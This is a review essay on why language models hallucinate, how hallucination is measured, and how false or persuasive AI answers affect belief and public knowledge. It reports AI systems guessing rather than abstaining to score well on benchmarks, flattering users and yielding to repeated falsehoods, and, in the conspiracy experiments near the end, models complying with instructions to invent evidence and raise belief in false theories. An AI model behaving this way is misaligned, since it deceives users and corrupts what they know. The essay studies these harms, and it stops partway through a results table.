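# How False Outputs from Language Models Affect Knowledge, Trust and the Information Environment

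## What a hallucination is and how often current models produce one

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In 2025, at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information, according to a survey cited in *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025). Some of the answers they get are false but read as fluently and confidently as the rest.

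A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact when no one has instructed it to deceive. It can leave a reader with a false belief or make them warier of the next answer. If someone copies it into a journal article or a court filing, it also affects people who never used the model.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report that in May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

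Hallucination overlaps with misinformation, disinformation and ordinary human error. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above the company's search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were true. Google did not intend to mislead anyone, so the summary was a hallucination. A reader who believed it and told a friend would have spread misinformation, which is false information in circulation, whatever the intention behind it. If a manufacturer had made up the bees to sell computers, the story would have been disinformation, which people spread to deceive. Ordinary human error involves no machine, as when a teacher misremembers a date and tells the class.

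Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what it predicts the user wants to hear. For example, a model may agree that a square has five sides after a user repeatedly insists that it does. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models under this kind of pressure. They affirmed the repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it. Unlike an invented birthday, this kind of false statement originates with the user.

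Whether hallucinations count as misinformation is not settled. Shao calls them "a distinct form of misinformation" at the start of the essay but describes them at the end as different from misinformation. The distinction matters mostly for deciding how to respond, since fact-checking and similar measures often assume a communicator with beliefs or motives, and hallucinations don't come from one.

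### Why models guess

Developers train a language model in two stages, and Kalai and colleagues find a cause of hallucination in each. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate the distribution of text in a large corpus. Kalai and colleagues use an easier task to prove that, in general, the model will make errors even if the corpus contains none.

Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the corpus and half random falsehoods. Sort the pile by the probability that the model assigns to each statement: above a certain threshold, call it valid; below, call it an error. Some of these verdicts will be wrong. The theorem ties the share of wrong verdicts to the share of false statements the model produces when it writes freely:

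rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − two corrections

The first correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. The second measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text. Both are small in the cases of interest. The first is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep the second small.

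Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if someone's birthday never appears in the training data, the model cannot tell it from the other 364 dates. For arbitrary facts like these, the theory predicts that the hallucination rate after pretraining will be at least as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

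Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Pretraining does not produce such a model because it would imitate the corpus poorly. The theorem does not depend on next-word prediction, and it does not rule out a finished model that abstains, that is, says it does not know instead of answering. It therefore supports a weaker claim than that of Shao, who calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" and expects them to last as long as models work by predicting the next word.

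In the second stage of training, post-training, developers refine the model, often specifically to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to how developers grade the results. Most benchmarks (the standard tests on which developers compare their models) give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention, like an exam without negative marking. Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

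Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining a better choice than guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A guess that is 60% likely to be right then scores an average of −0.6 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3), so the model does better to abstain. Guessing breaks even at 75% confidence, or at 50% if the penalty is 1 point.

This argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of any particular model's guessing comes from the grading. They want the established benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would leave the main incentive in place.

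### What a hallucination rate counts

The same test results can produce different published hallucination rates. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10, it is wrong on 30% of all questions, 33% of the 90 it tried to answer, and 75% of the 40 it did not get right.

The third measure comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It is designed to measure what a model can recall and whether it abstains when its knowledge runs out. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, and tells us little about how often a user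 will encounter a false one.

Even specialist writers mix the two up. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. That can't be right, because correct and wrong answers would then add up to 142%. The model was wrong on 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 40% of the whole test.

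The benchmark's main score, called the index, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Five months earlier, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded was 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

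If Fable 5.1 got 67% of all questions right and its index was 43, it got roughly 24% wrong, or nearly three quarters of those it did not get right. One of the strongest models of autumn 2026 therefore still tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it did not know the answer to a hard question. The scoring may partly explain this, since a one-point penalty still favours guessing when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

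MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the table in September, at 1%. When it lacked the right answer, it almost always abstained or gave only a partial answer. That doesn't make it a good reference source, but it does show that a model can avoid guessing.

AA-Omniscience consists of single questions with short answers, while *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a working conversation. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model, playing the user, follows each with two more. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then searches the web for evidence, including the full text of the sources, and checks whether it supports the claim. A claim fails if it is false or unsupported.

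The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Without search, the same model's rate was twice as high, at about 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search hallucinated in 38.2% of cases. Both models date from late 2025 and have had several successors, so these rates are probably out of date. The difference search made to Claude Opus 4.5 is more useful, because it comes from one model on one set of questions.

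### Invented references in 2026

The best evidence on how fast such figures age comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published in November 2026. Queen and Zou (2026), both Stanford researchers, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and compared the size of the effect in September 2026 with its size in the original paper. They called a finding expired if a fifth of the effect or less remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

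One of the expired findings concerns fabricated citations, which refer to works that do not exist. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and saw fabricated citations only rarely. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, reports that the newest models' fabrication rates are at or near zero. Some other models still invent citations, but the finding counts as expired because that verdict describes the trend across the whole panel.

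Hallucinations in niche domains are less common than before but still occur. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold, including the finding that models drop a correct answer when the user objects. But models have become more likely to praise whatever users say they prefer, and may praise a bad poem because its author likes it.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) seems to contradict the good news about references. On 10 March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of brain injuries, strokes and severe seizures. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced each reference, searched for all 300 in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other services. They found no matching publication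 for 85 (28.3%). In total, 55% of the references either had no matching publication or contained errors such as a wrong year or a misspelled author. Seifi and Seyfi call all of these hallucinations, which is yet another meaning of the word.

| Model | Any error | Major error or fabricated | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |

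The choice of models explains some of the difference from Queen and Zou's results. All three models are older than GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet 5.5. Age can't explain all of the difference, because DeepSeek-V3 was already in use in May 2025 and did by far the best of the three. Grok-4 did worst, even though it had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so broad factual recall evidently does not guarantee accurate references.

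The instructions given to a model also affect how often it invents references. Seifi and Seyfi turned web search off, told the models to rely on their training data, and asked for exactly ten references from 2020 or later. They also told the models not to fabricate anything, so a model that could recall only six suitable papers had to either list fewer than ten or invent some. A clinician who leaves search on would probably see fewer invented references, but still some. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the web addresses that ten models and research agents gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of web pages, and had probably never existed.

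The fabrication rate also depends on the subject. A specialist paper from 2022 may appear in the training data only once or twice, which makes it similar to Kalai's birthday. Shao cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were fake when the questions concerned science with a broad, established consensus. Within neurocritical care, the fabrication rate ranged from 6.7% for blood pressure management after a brain haemorrhage to 50% for the combined monitoring of several brain functions. These numbers are rough because there were only ten references per model and topic. On raised intracranial pressure, Grok-4 invented none of its references, while GPT-5.3 invented seven out of ten. Still, high rates in a narrow specialty fit Queen and Zou's conclusion that niche hallucinations have weakened but not disappeared, and the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline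 figures.

When Seifi and Seyfi published their results in August 2026, DeepSeek-V3 had been in use for at least fifteen months. A lag of that length is common. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compare language models, and the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. More than two thirds of the 2026 publications tested models at least a year old. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 article that found doctoral students better than generative AI at certain exam questions, based on answers from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Results from an older model will probably overstate how often a new one invents references and understate how readily it praises what the user already likes.

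## How writers divide the harm: single answers, users and society

A hallucination rate measures how often a model is wrong, but not how much harm its errors do. An invented fact does much more harm when a reader copies it into an encyclopedia than when the reader dismisses it. Several writers have tried to classify these effects, and they disagree about whether false answers are the main problem.

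### Three layers of harm

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen divide the harm into three layers: the output, the user and society. They mainly criticize the habit, common among regulators, of treating accuracy as the cure for hallucination.

The knowledge a user gets from a single answer is unstable because, even when the answer is right, the user can't see what it rests on or whether the next one will be right too. Some errors are obvious. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false story that he had murdered his children. Li and colleagues also worry about errors that are rare and hard to spot. If 0.2% of a model's legal answers are wrong, a lawyer who asks 500 questions should expect one false answer and may not be able to tell from the wording which one it is.

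An answer can also harm a user without containing anything false. In 2025, ChatGPT users reported that it had steered them towards buying a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer called this a hallucination and said that the company did not run advertisements. Such an answer might contain no factual errors, yet it pushes the user towards a purchase that has little to do with the question. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models can sway people. In it, GPT-4 tailored its arguments to each person and outperformed human persuaders in 64.4% of cases. The experiment tested persuasion in general, so it doesn't show that making a model more accurate makes it more manipulative.

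For society, the main worry is that many people will receive the same narrow view. Suppose someone asks whether raising the minimum wage destroys jobs. The model correctly describes three real studies that found no job losses but leaves out the studies that did find losses, so the user wrongly concludes that economists agree. Li and colleagues call this a consensus illusion. If millions of people get this answer, those who hold the other view may start to think they are alone and stop arguing for it.

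The evidence for this last step is thin. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) with 293 writers, in which stories written with AI help resembled one another more than stories written without it. But similarity among short stories is weak evidence for a false consensus about economics. Li and colleagues also predict that personalised answers divide people into separate groups, while the models' shared defaults draw everyone towards the mainstream. They admit that these opposing effects might cancel out but think that both can happen at once. Perhaps they can, but the theory is hard to test until someone specifies where to expect more division and where to expect more uniformity.

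### Whether flattery is a hallucination

Li and colleagues define hallucination as broadly as they define the harm. Several of their seven categories don't require a false statement. They count invented sources as hallucination, but also excessive praise, a deferential tone, oversimplification, answering a sentence instead of translating it, and giving worse answers to people who make typos.

Answers can cause harm without stating anything false. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, showed answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview to ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, in six focus groups about vaccines, opioid addiction and violence between partners. One answer advised people with abusive partners to set boundaries, but a professional explained that announcing a boundary to an abuser can set off worse abuse. Others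 pointed out that a safety plan should always come first, so an otherwise accurate answer that leaves it out is harmful. Participants also noticed that models often answer in lists, which readers may mistake for rankings.

Zhou and colleagues use the term "low-quality information" rather than calling all of this hallucination, and they divide it into nine types, including misinformation, dangerous advice, exaggeration and the omission of critical details. We can't tell from their study how common any of these are. The researchers also warned participants that models can be inaccurate before showing them the answers, and later asked them to think of bad consequences, so participants were likely to name some. Still, the example of the boundaries is enough to show that a plausible answer can be dangerous.

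Naming these problems separately is useful. An auditor can search for a cited article and find that it doesn't exist, but there is no comparable test for oversimplification, because every short answer leaves something out. In Queen and Zou's results, invented references became rarer while praise for users' preferences became more common, and a single hallucination rate covering both would hide these opposite trends. The remedies also differ, since a model that has learned to abstain may still flatter its users.

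The broad definition also makes it too easy for Li and colleagues to argue that accuracy alone can't eliminate hallucination. If flattery is a kind of hallucination, and a model can flatter without getting any facts wrong, then their conclusion is partly true by definition. Their list of harms is useful, but it is clearer to keep the word "hallucination" for false or unsupported statements and to treat flattery as a separate harm.

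### From one reader to a whole profession

Shao's essay *New sources of inaccuracy?* covers only inaccurate content and divides the subject into supply, which is how a model generates an error, and demand, which is how people interpret it and react. On the supply side, Shao lists as sources of error questions that nobody can yet answer, gaps and biases in the data, the opacity of the models, and weak checks on their output. On the demand side, Shao distinguishes between institutions, groups and individuals.

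Google's story about microscopic bees illustrates this division. On the supply side, no filter caught the April Fools' joke. On the demand side, someone read a confidently worded summary and may have passed it on to friends. At the level of institutions, fact-checkers had no author to challenge. Dividing the harm this way helps to find a remedy, because removing one joke from the data does not help a reader who believes every fluent summary.

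Supply and demand are not always easy to separate. A vague question makes a hallucination more likely, so the person who receives the error may have helped cause it. Even Shao's earlier version of the essay, *Beyond Misinformation* (2025), lists "probabilistic modeling" under demand in a table on AI errors, although the term describes how a model generates text, which is a matter of supply. Shao calls the framework provisional and says that researchers still need to test whether hallucinations are especially persuasive. The demand side therefore consists mostly of open questions.

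Shao traces an error from the model to its audience. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, is more concerned with what happens when many people change their habits at once. Hila first distinguishes understanding why something is true from getting it from a source that is usually right. A builder can reasonably use Pythagoras's theorem without being able to prove it, because other people have checked the proof and could check it again. Nobody has time to understand everything, so a society needs both kinds of knowledge.

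Hila fears that language models will upset the balance. For example, a structural engineer who accepts a model's calculation for a bridge without following the reasoning understands less about that bridge, which is a local threat. If enough engineers do the same, the profession has fewer people who can catch mistakes or improve safety standards, and the threat becomes global. The global threat then worsens the local one, because new engineers join a profession that expects less understanding of them. The models also get worse, since they draw on what people have already worked out.

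All of this can happen without a false answer. Errors spread more easily when fewer people can recognise them, and Hila lists the transmission of error as one of four threats. The other three are weaker standards of evidence, weaker incentives to learn and the spread of ignorance. A model that is nearly always right could cause all of those three, and people are more tempted to rely on a reliable model.

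Hila presents no measurements, and much depends on what people do with the effort they save. Hila agrees that when computers took over much calculation, people moved on to harder intellectual work, but the worry is that generative AI may take over that work too. Hila also concedes that the decline might correct itself, because people would have new reasons to think for themselves if the pool of reliable knowledge stopped growing. Engineers who could still check a bridge by hand, for example, would become more valuable, though that might not happen until after a bridge had collapsed.

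### When the answer is true

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that people can lose something by relying on a chatbot's answer even when it is true. They use the word Epistemia for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine traditionally gave its users a list of pages to compare, while a chatbot gives them one finished answer. Two people might both learn, correctly, that a certain medicine is safe during pregnancy, one by comparing several sources and working out why they disagreed, and the other by reading a sentence from a chatbot. In the authors' view, the second person has missed out on evaluating the claim.

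Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that Epistemia "does not depend on error rates", and they expect it to become more dangerous as models improve. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. They argue that calling trust excessive assumes the system could deserve trust, and that a language model can't because it has no way of forming, testing or revising beliefs.

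Quattrociocchi and colleagues support this view by comparing human and machine judgment in seven stages, from perception to values. Some of the comparisons are overstated. They say that language models entirely lack metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own uncertainty) and must always produce an answer. But MiniCPM5-1B almost never gave a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience when it lacked the right one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reply that "I'm not sure" is only more generated text. But the important thing for a user is whether that text appears when the model doesn't know the answer, which researchers can measure. The claim that models do no genuine reasoning rests on tests from 2025 and earlier and is less convincing now.

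The part of the thesis about users doesn't need these claims. It faces a different objection, that people have always accepted claims they haven't evaluated. Most of us believe what a doctor tells us about a medicine, and on Hila's account we are often right to. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who put great weight on accountability, can reasonably answer that the doctor can give reasons and take responsibility for a mistake. But if a chatbot accurately reports what a medical authority has decided, someone accountable has evaluated that claim too. The danger is greatest when no one accountable has evaluated the claim, and users can't tell this from how the answer looks.

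Epistemia is also hard to define. An article in Scientific American by one of the researchers behind the term describes it as a simulation of knowledge that an observer can't tell from the real thing. That description is about how an answer looks, while the paper's definition is about what has happened to evaluation. A person could be unable to tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge and still check every answer. Researchers could test the paper's version by giving two groups the same true answer, one through a chatbot and the other through a set of sources, and seeing which group could better defend it or revise it when given new evidence.

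### The accuracy paradox

If true answers can do harm, then better models might do more of it. Li and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox: efforts to reduce hallucination by making models more accurate can make existing harms worse or create new ones. They apply the idea to manipulation and diversity of opinion as well, but its clearest form concerns checking. It goes like this:

1. Models become more accurate.
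2. Users notice, and start to treat a good overall record as a reason to believe each answer.
3. They therefore check fewer answers.
4. Some answers are still wrong.
5. More errors, or more harmful ones, therefore slip through.

The first four statements could all be true and the fifth false. It depends on how much accuracy improves and how much checking declines, which a simple formula makes clear:

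undetected errors = error rate × share of answers left unchecked

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and users check 80% of its answers, 20% go unchecked and 2% of all answers are errors that nobody detects. The table compares this case with two possible futures.

| | Error rate | Answers checked | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Somewhat better model | 5% | 20% | 4% |
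| Much better model | 1% | 10% | 0.9% |

The somewhat better model halves the error rate, but the share of answers that users don't check quadruples, so undetected errors double. Users check the much better model even less, but its errors are so rare that fewer go undetected.

The paradox also has a limit, because undetected errors can't outnumber errors. If 2% of answers are undetected errors today, a model that is wrong less than 2% of the time will let fewer errors through even if nobody checks it. Li and colleagues warn that an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% would still create serious difficulties in law and medicine. That may be true, but a model with a 0.2% error rate would let more errors through than one with a 10% error rate only if users of the worse model had checked more than 98% of its answers.

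The formula assumes that a check always exposes the error. If checks catch only half of the errors they cover, undetected errors fall from 6% to 4.5% with the somewhat better model. The paradox disappears because the checks users gave up weren't protecting them very well. The paradox is therefore most likely to arise among people who check often and well, such as careful lawyers, and less likely among people who only glance at a second website.

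The formula also assumes that people check right and wrong answers equally often. Someone who looks up only suspicious answers may catch most of the errors with few checks. This could become less effective as models improve, if the remaining errors are the ones that look most plausible.

To find out which case holds, researchers would need to give similar users more and less accurate versions of a model, and enough time to notice the difference. They would then need to record how often each version was wrong on the questions those users asked, how often the users checked the wrong answers, and how often a check exposed the error. A benchmark score can't replace the error rate on users' own questions, because benchmark developers often choose questions for their difficulty.

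Li and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. This does not by itself show that people check less because models are more accurate. They may stop checking because a model's answers sound confident, or because they are busy. If they would stop regardless of accuracy, greater accuracy reduces undetected errors and there is no paradox.

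### What the formula leaves out

A count of undetected errors doesn't include the benefit of right answers. A user who asks the somewhat better model 100 questions ends up with two more undetected errors, but also gets 95 right answers instead of 90 and spends less time checking. For questions about films, most people would prefer the better model.

They might not accept it for questions about medicines, where one wrong dose can do more harm than a hundred right answers do good. The formula gives every error the same weight. If developers fix the common mistakes first, the remaining errors may concern rare diseases or unusual legal problems, where a mistake does more harm and few people know enough to notice it. The number of undetected errors could then fall while the total harm rose.

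The formula also gives a rate, and people may ask more questions once a model improves. The much better model leaves 0.9 undetected errors per 100 questions, so a user who went from 100 questions to 300 would end up with 2.7, compared with two before.

Finally, it matters whether people receive different errors or the same one. Doctors who each misremember a different dose can correct one another, but if they all get the same wrong dose from the same model, a second opinion only makes them more confident. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a related problem with a mathematical model of AI systems that pool what people believe. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every environment the paper considers. If a single global system replaces them, people learn less about at least one aspect of the world. This result is theoretical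 and doesn't measure the size of the loss, but it suggests that having several mediocre sources can have advantages over relying on a single good one.

### Harm without any errors

Even with all these additions, the formula would miss the harm that Hila describes, because it counts only false answers. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present an economic model in which greater accuracy can reduce what a society knows. They assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. In their model, a person who makes the effort to learn about a case also adds a little to the community's general knowledge.

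*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of this theory, gives the example of a doctor working through a difficult diagnosis. The doctor learns about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. The doctor does all the work but gets only part of the benefit, so people make too little effort even without AI. Accurate AI recommendations then give them less reason to try. General knowledge shrinks, and the AI's advice eventually gets worse because it draws on that knowledge.

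In the extreme case, general knowledge vanishes even though the AI gives high-quality personal advice. This happens only if the AI's accuracy exceeds a certain threshold and people cut their effort sharply in response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* stresses the second condition. Doctors may keep working through diagnoses because their profession expects it, their hospital requires it or they are curious, which would make collapse unlikely.

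The model also implies that welfare can be highest at some intermediate level of accuracy. A summary from MIT concludes from this that there should be a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Li and colleagues don't go nearly as far, and say that developers should keep improving accuracy. Their position is the stronger one for now. A cap would certainly give people worse answers than they could have had, while the collapse it is meant to prevent depends on how sharply people cut their effort. A theoretical model can explain why that response matters, but its size has to be measured by observing people.

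## Experiments on whether people believe false answers

Whether the accuracy paradox holds depends partly on how often people notice that an answer is wrong. Surveys measure this poorly because people can't report errors they missed. Experimenters avoid this problem by deliberately showing people false answers.

The simplest experiments test whether people can detect false answers by asking them to rate how accurate an answer seems. A good test includes both true and false answers and measures the gap between their ratings, because a reader who distrusts everything would reject the true answers along with the false ones.

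Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers and versions with minor or major hallucinations. Participants rated the genuine text as the most accurate, followed by the minor hallucinations and then the major ones. People can therefore tell the difference to some extent, but small errors are harder to spot. Some participants also saw a warning that the text might be inaccurate. It lowered their ratings of the false versions without significantly lowering those of the genuine text, so it seems to have made people more discerning and not just more suspicious. It is unclear whether the warning would still work on people who had seen it under every answer for a year.

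People asked to look for faults also miss them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluency and let wrong but well-written answers pass. They also tended to confuse criteria, such as correctness and relevance. But the tasks and the scoring forms both changed from round to round, so it's hard to know how much of the decline came from the denser material. Fatigue or an unfamiliar form might have had the same effect.

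### Whether a friendly tone makes false answers more convincing

A chatbot can sound certain, warm or human as well as fluent, and any of these cues might make a false answer convincing. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, varied how certain the chatbot sounded and how human its wording was. Neither had a significant effect on how much their 606 participants trusted it.

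Other researchers did find effects, but not all in the same direction. A Penn State study that McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* found that people were more inclined to trust a more conversational chatbot even when it gave them misinformation. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm tone made people agree with more of a chatbot's wrong answers. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that people taking a difficult quiz with a chatbot were less likely to fall for its errors when it was polite.

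These results don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot can be polite without being warm or chatty. The experimenters also measured different things. Kellij and Kerstholt measured trust, and someone can distrust chatbots in general but still accept a particular wrong answer. The evidence so far doesn't support a simple rule that friendlier chatbots mislead people more.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

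To find out whether an answer changed anyone's mind, researchers need to know what people believed beforehand, not just how accurate they rated the answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured belief before and after a conversation in four experiments with a total of 3,996 American adults.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages before rating the theory again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false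 and 2% as true, with the rest in between.

For the first experiment, the researchers removed almost all the safeguards from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by an average of 13.6 points, from about 55, when the model argued for it, and fell by an average of 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In exploratory analyses, belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered moved in the same direction.

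The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and produced similar results. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points when the model was told to promote it and fell by 12.9 points when the model was told to argue against it. The standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to, the same rate as the version without safeguards.

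One participant in this experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and initially rated their belief at 49. GPT-4o gave them invented evidence, and a few messages later they rated it at 99 and wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. This was an extreme case. In the first experiment, only 7% of the people who heard arguments for a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 16% of those who heard arguments against one. Arguments for a theory typically persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against one led a smaller number to largely abandon their belief.

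None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier work had found almost no change in belief in such groups. The gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups in the first experiment doesn't depend on assuming that a control group's beliefs would barely change, but the claim that the two effects are equal does. If answering the question twice lowered people's ratings by two points, the true effects would be about 16 points up and 10 down.

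Participants also rated the model more favorably when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more among those who had heard the case for the conspiracy. The model probably got better ratings when promoting a theory because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so it could agree with them instead of contradicting them. Users' ratings of an answer are therefore a poor guide to whether it is true.

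### Correcting the belief afterwards

Everyone who had talked to a promoting model then learned that it might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which a new instance of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. The participant whose belief had reached 99 ended at 10. Across the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving people nearly 6 points more sceptical than they had been at the start. Across the second, it fell by 15.4 points, again to below the starting level.

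This is encouraging evidence that people can give up a false belief they have just acquired, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The correcting model had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to deceive, so it could rebut the specific false claims. The correction also came immediately, and participants had just read that the AI might have misled them. Someone who reads a hallucination in ordinary use gets no such notice. They may never learn that it was false, or may come across the right answer months later without connecting it to what the chatbot told them.

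The researchers took all the ratings in a single session, so the experiments don't show how long the false belief or the correction would have lasted. The effects might fade, or people might forget the correction sooner than the original claim, in which case belief in it might gradually rise again.

### Telling the model to be accurate

The third experiment used the standard GPT-4o again, but the researchers no longer gave it permission to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but promotion raised it by only 4.6 points, a little over a third of its effect in the second experiment.

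The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't promote the theory, and often argued against it after starting to set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, its arguments had 64% of the effect they had without the instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory. By their figures, those conversations seem to account for slightly less than half of the improvement, and the weaker arguments for the rest.

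Costello and colleagues recruited the participants for each experiment separately, so a difference between the groups could also have contributed to the result. Participants in the third experiment were on average 11 years younger than those in the second. The age difference probably doesn't explain the result, because debunking worked about as well on the younger participants as on the older ones, and age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed.

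Even with the instruction, promotion still had some effect. An automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's supporting claims as false, down from 22.8% without the instruction, so the model was making its case mostly with true statements. Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. For example, an argument that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals might correctly mention that governments have experimented with seeding clouds, but omit that the white trails behind aircraft are mostly ice. The reader would come away with a false belief even though each sentence would pass a fact-check.

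The larger effects may not have required invented evidence. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all promoting conversations. The researchers didn't assign accuracy at random within that experiment, and more plausible theories may have needed fewer lies. Still, the result supports Zhou and colleagues' point about advice for people with abusive partners, that an answer can do harm through omissions, which checking its individual claims would not reveal.

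### Four newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024. For the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. They left each developer's safeguards in place and again gave the models permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told the models to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Supporting claims rated false | Change in belief |
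|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
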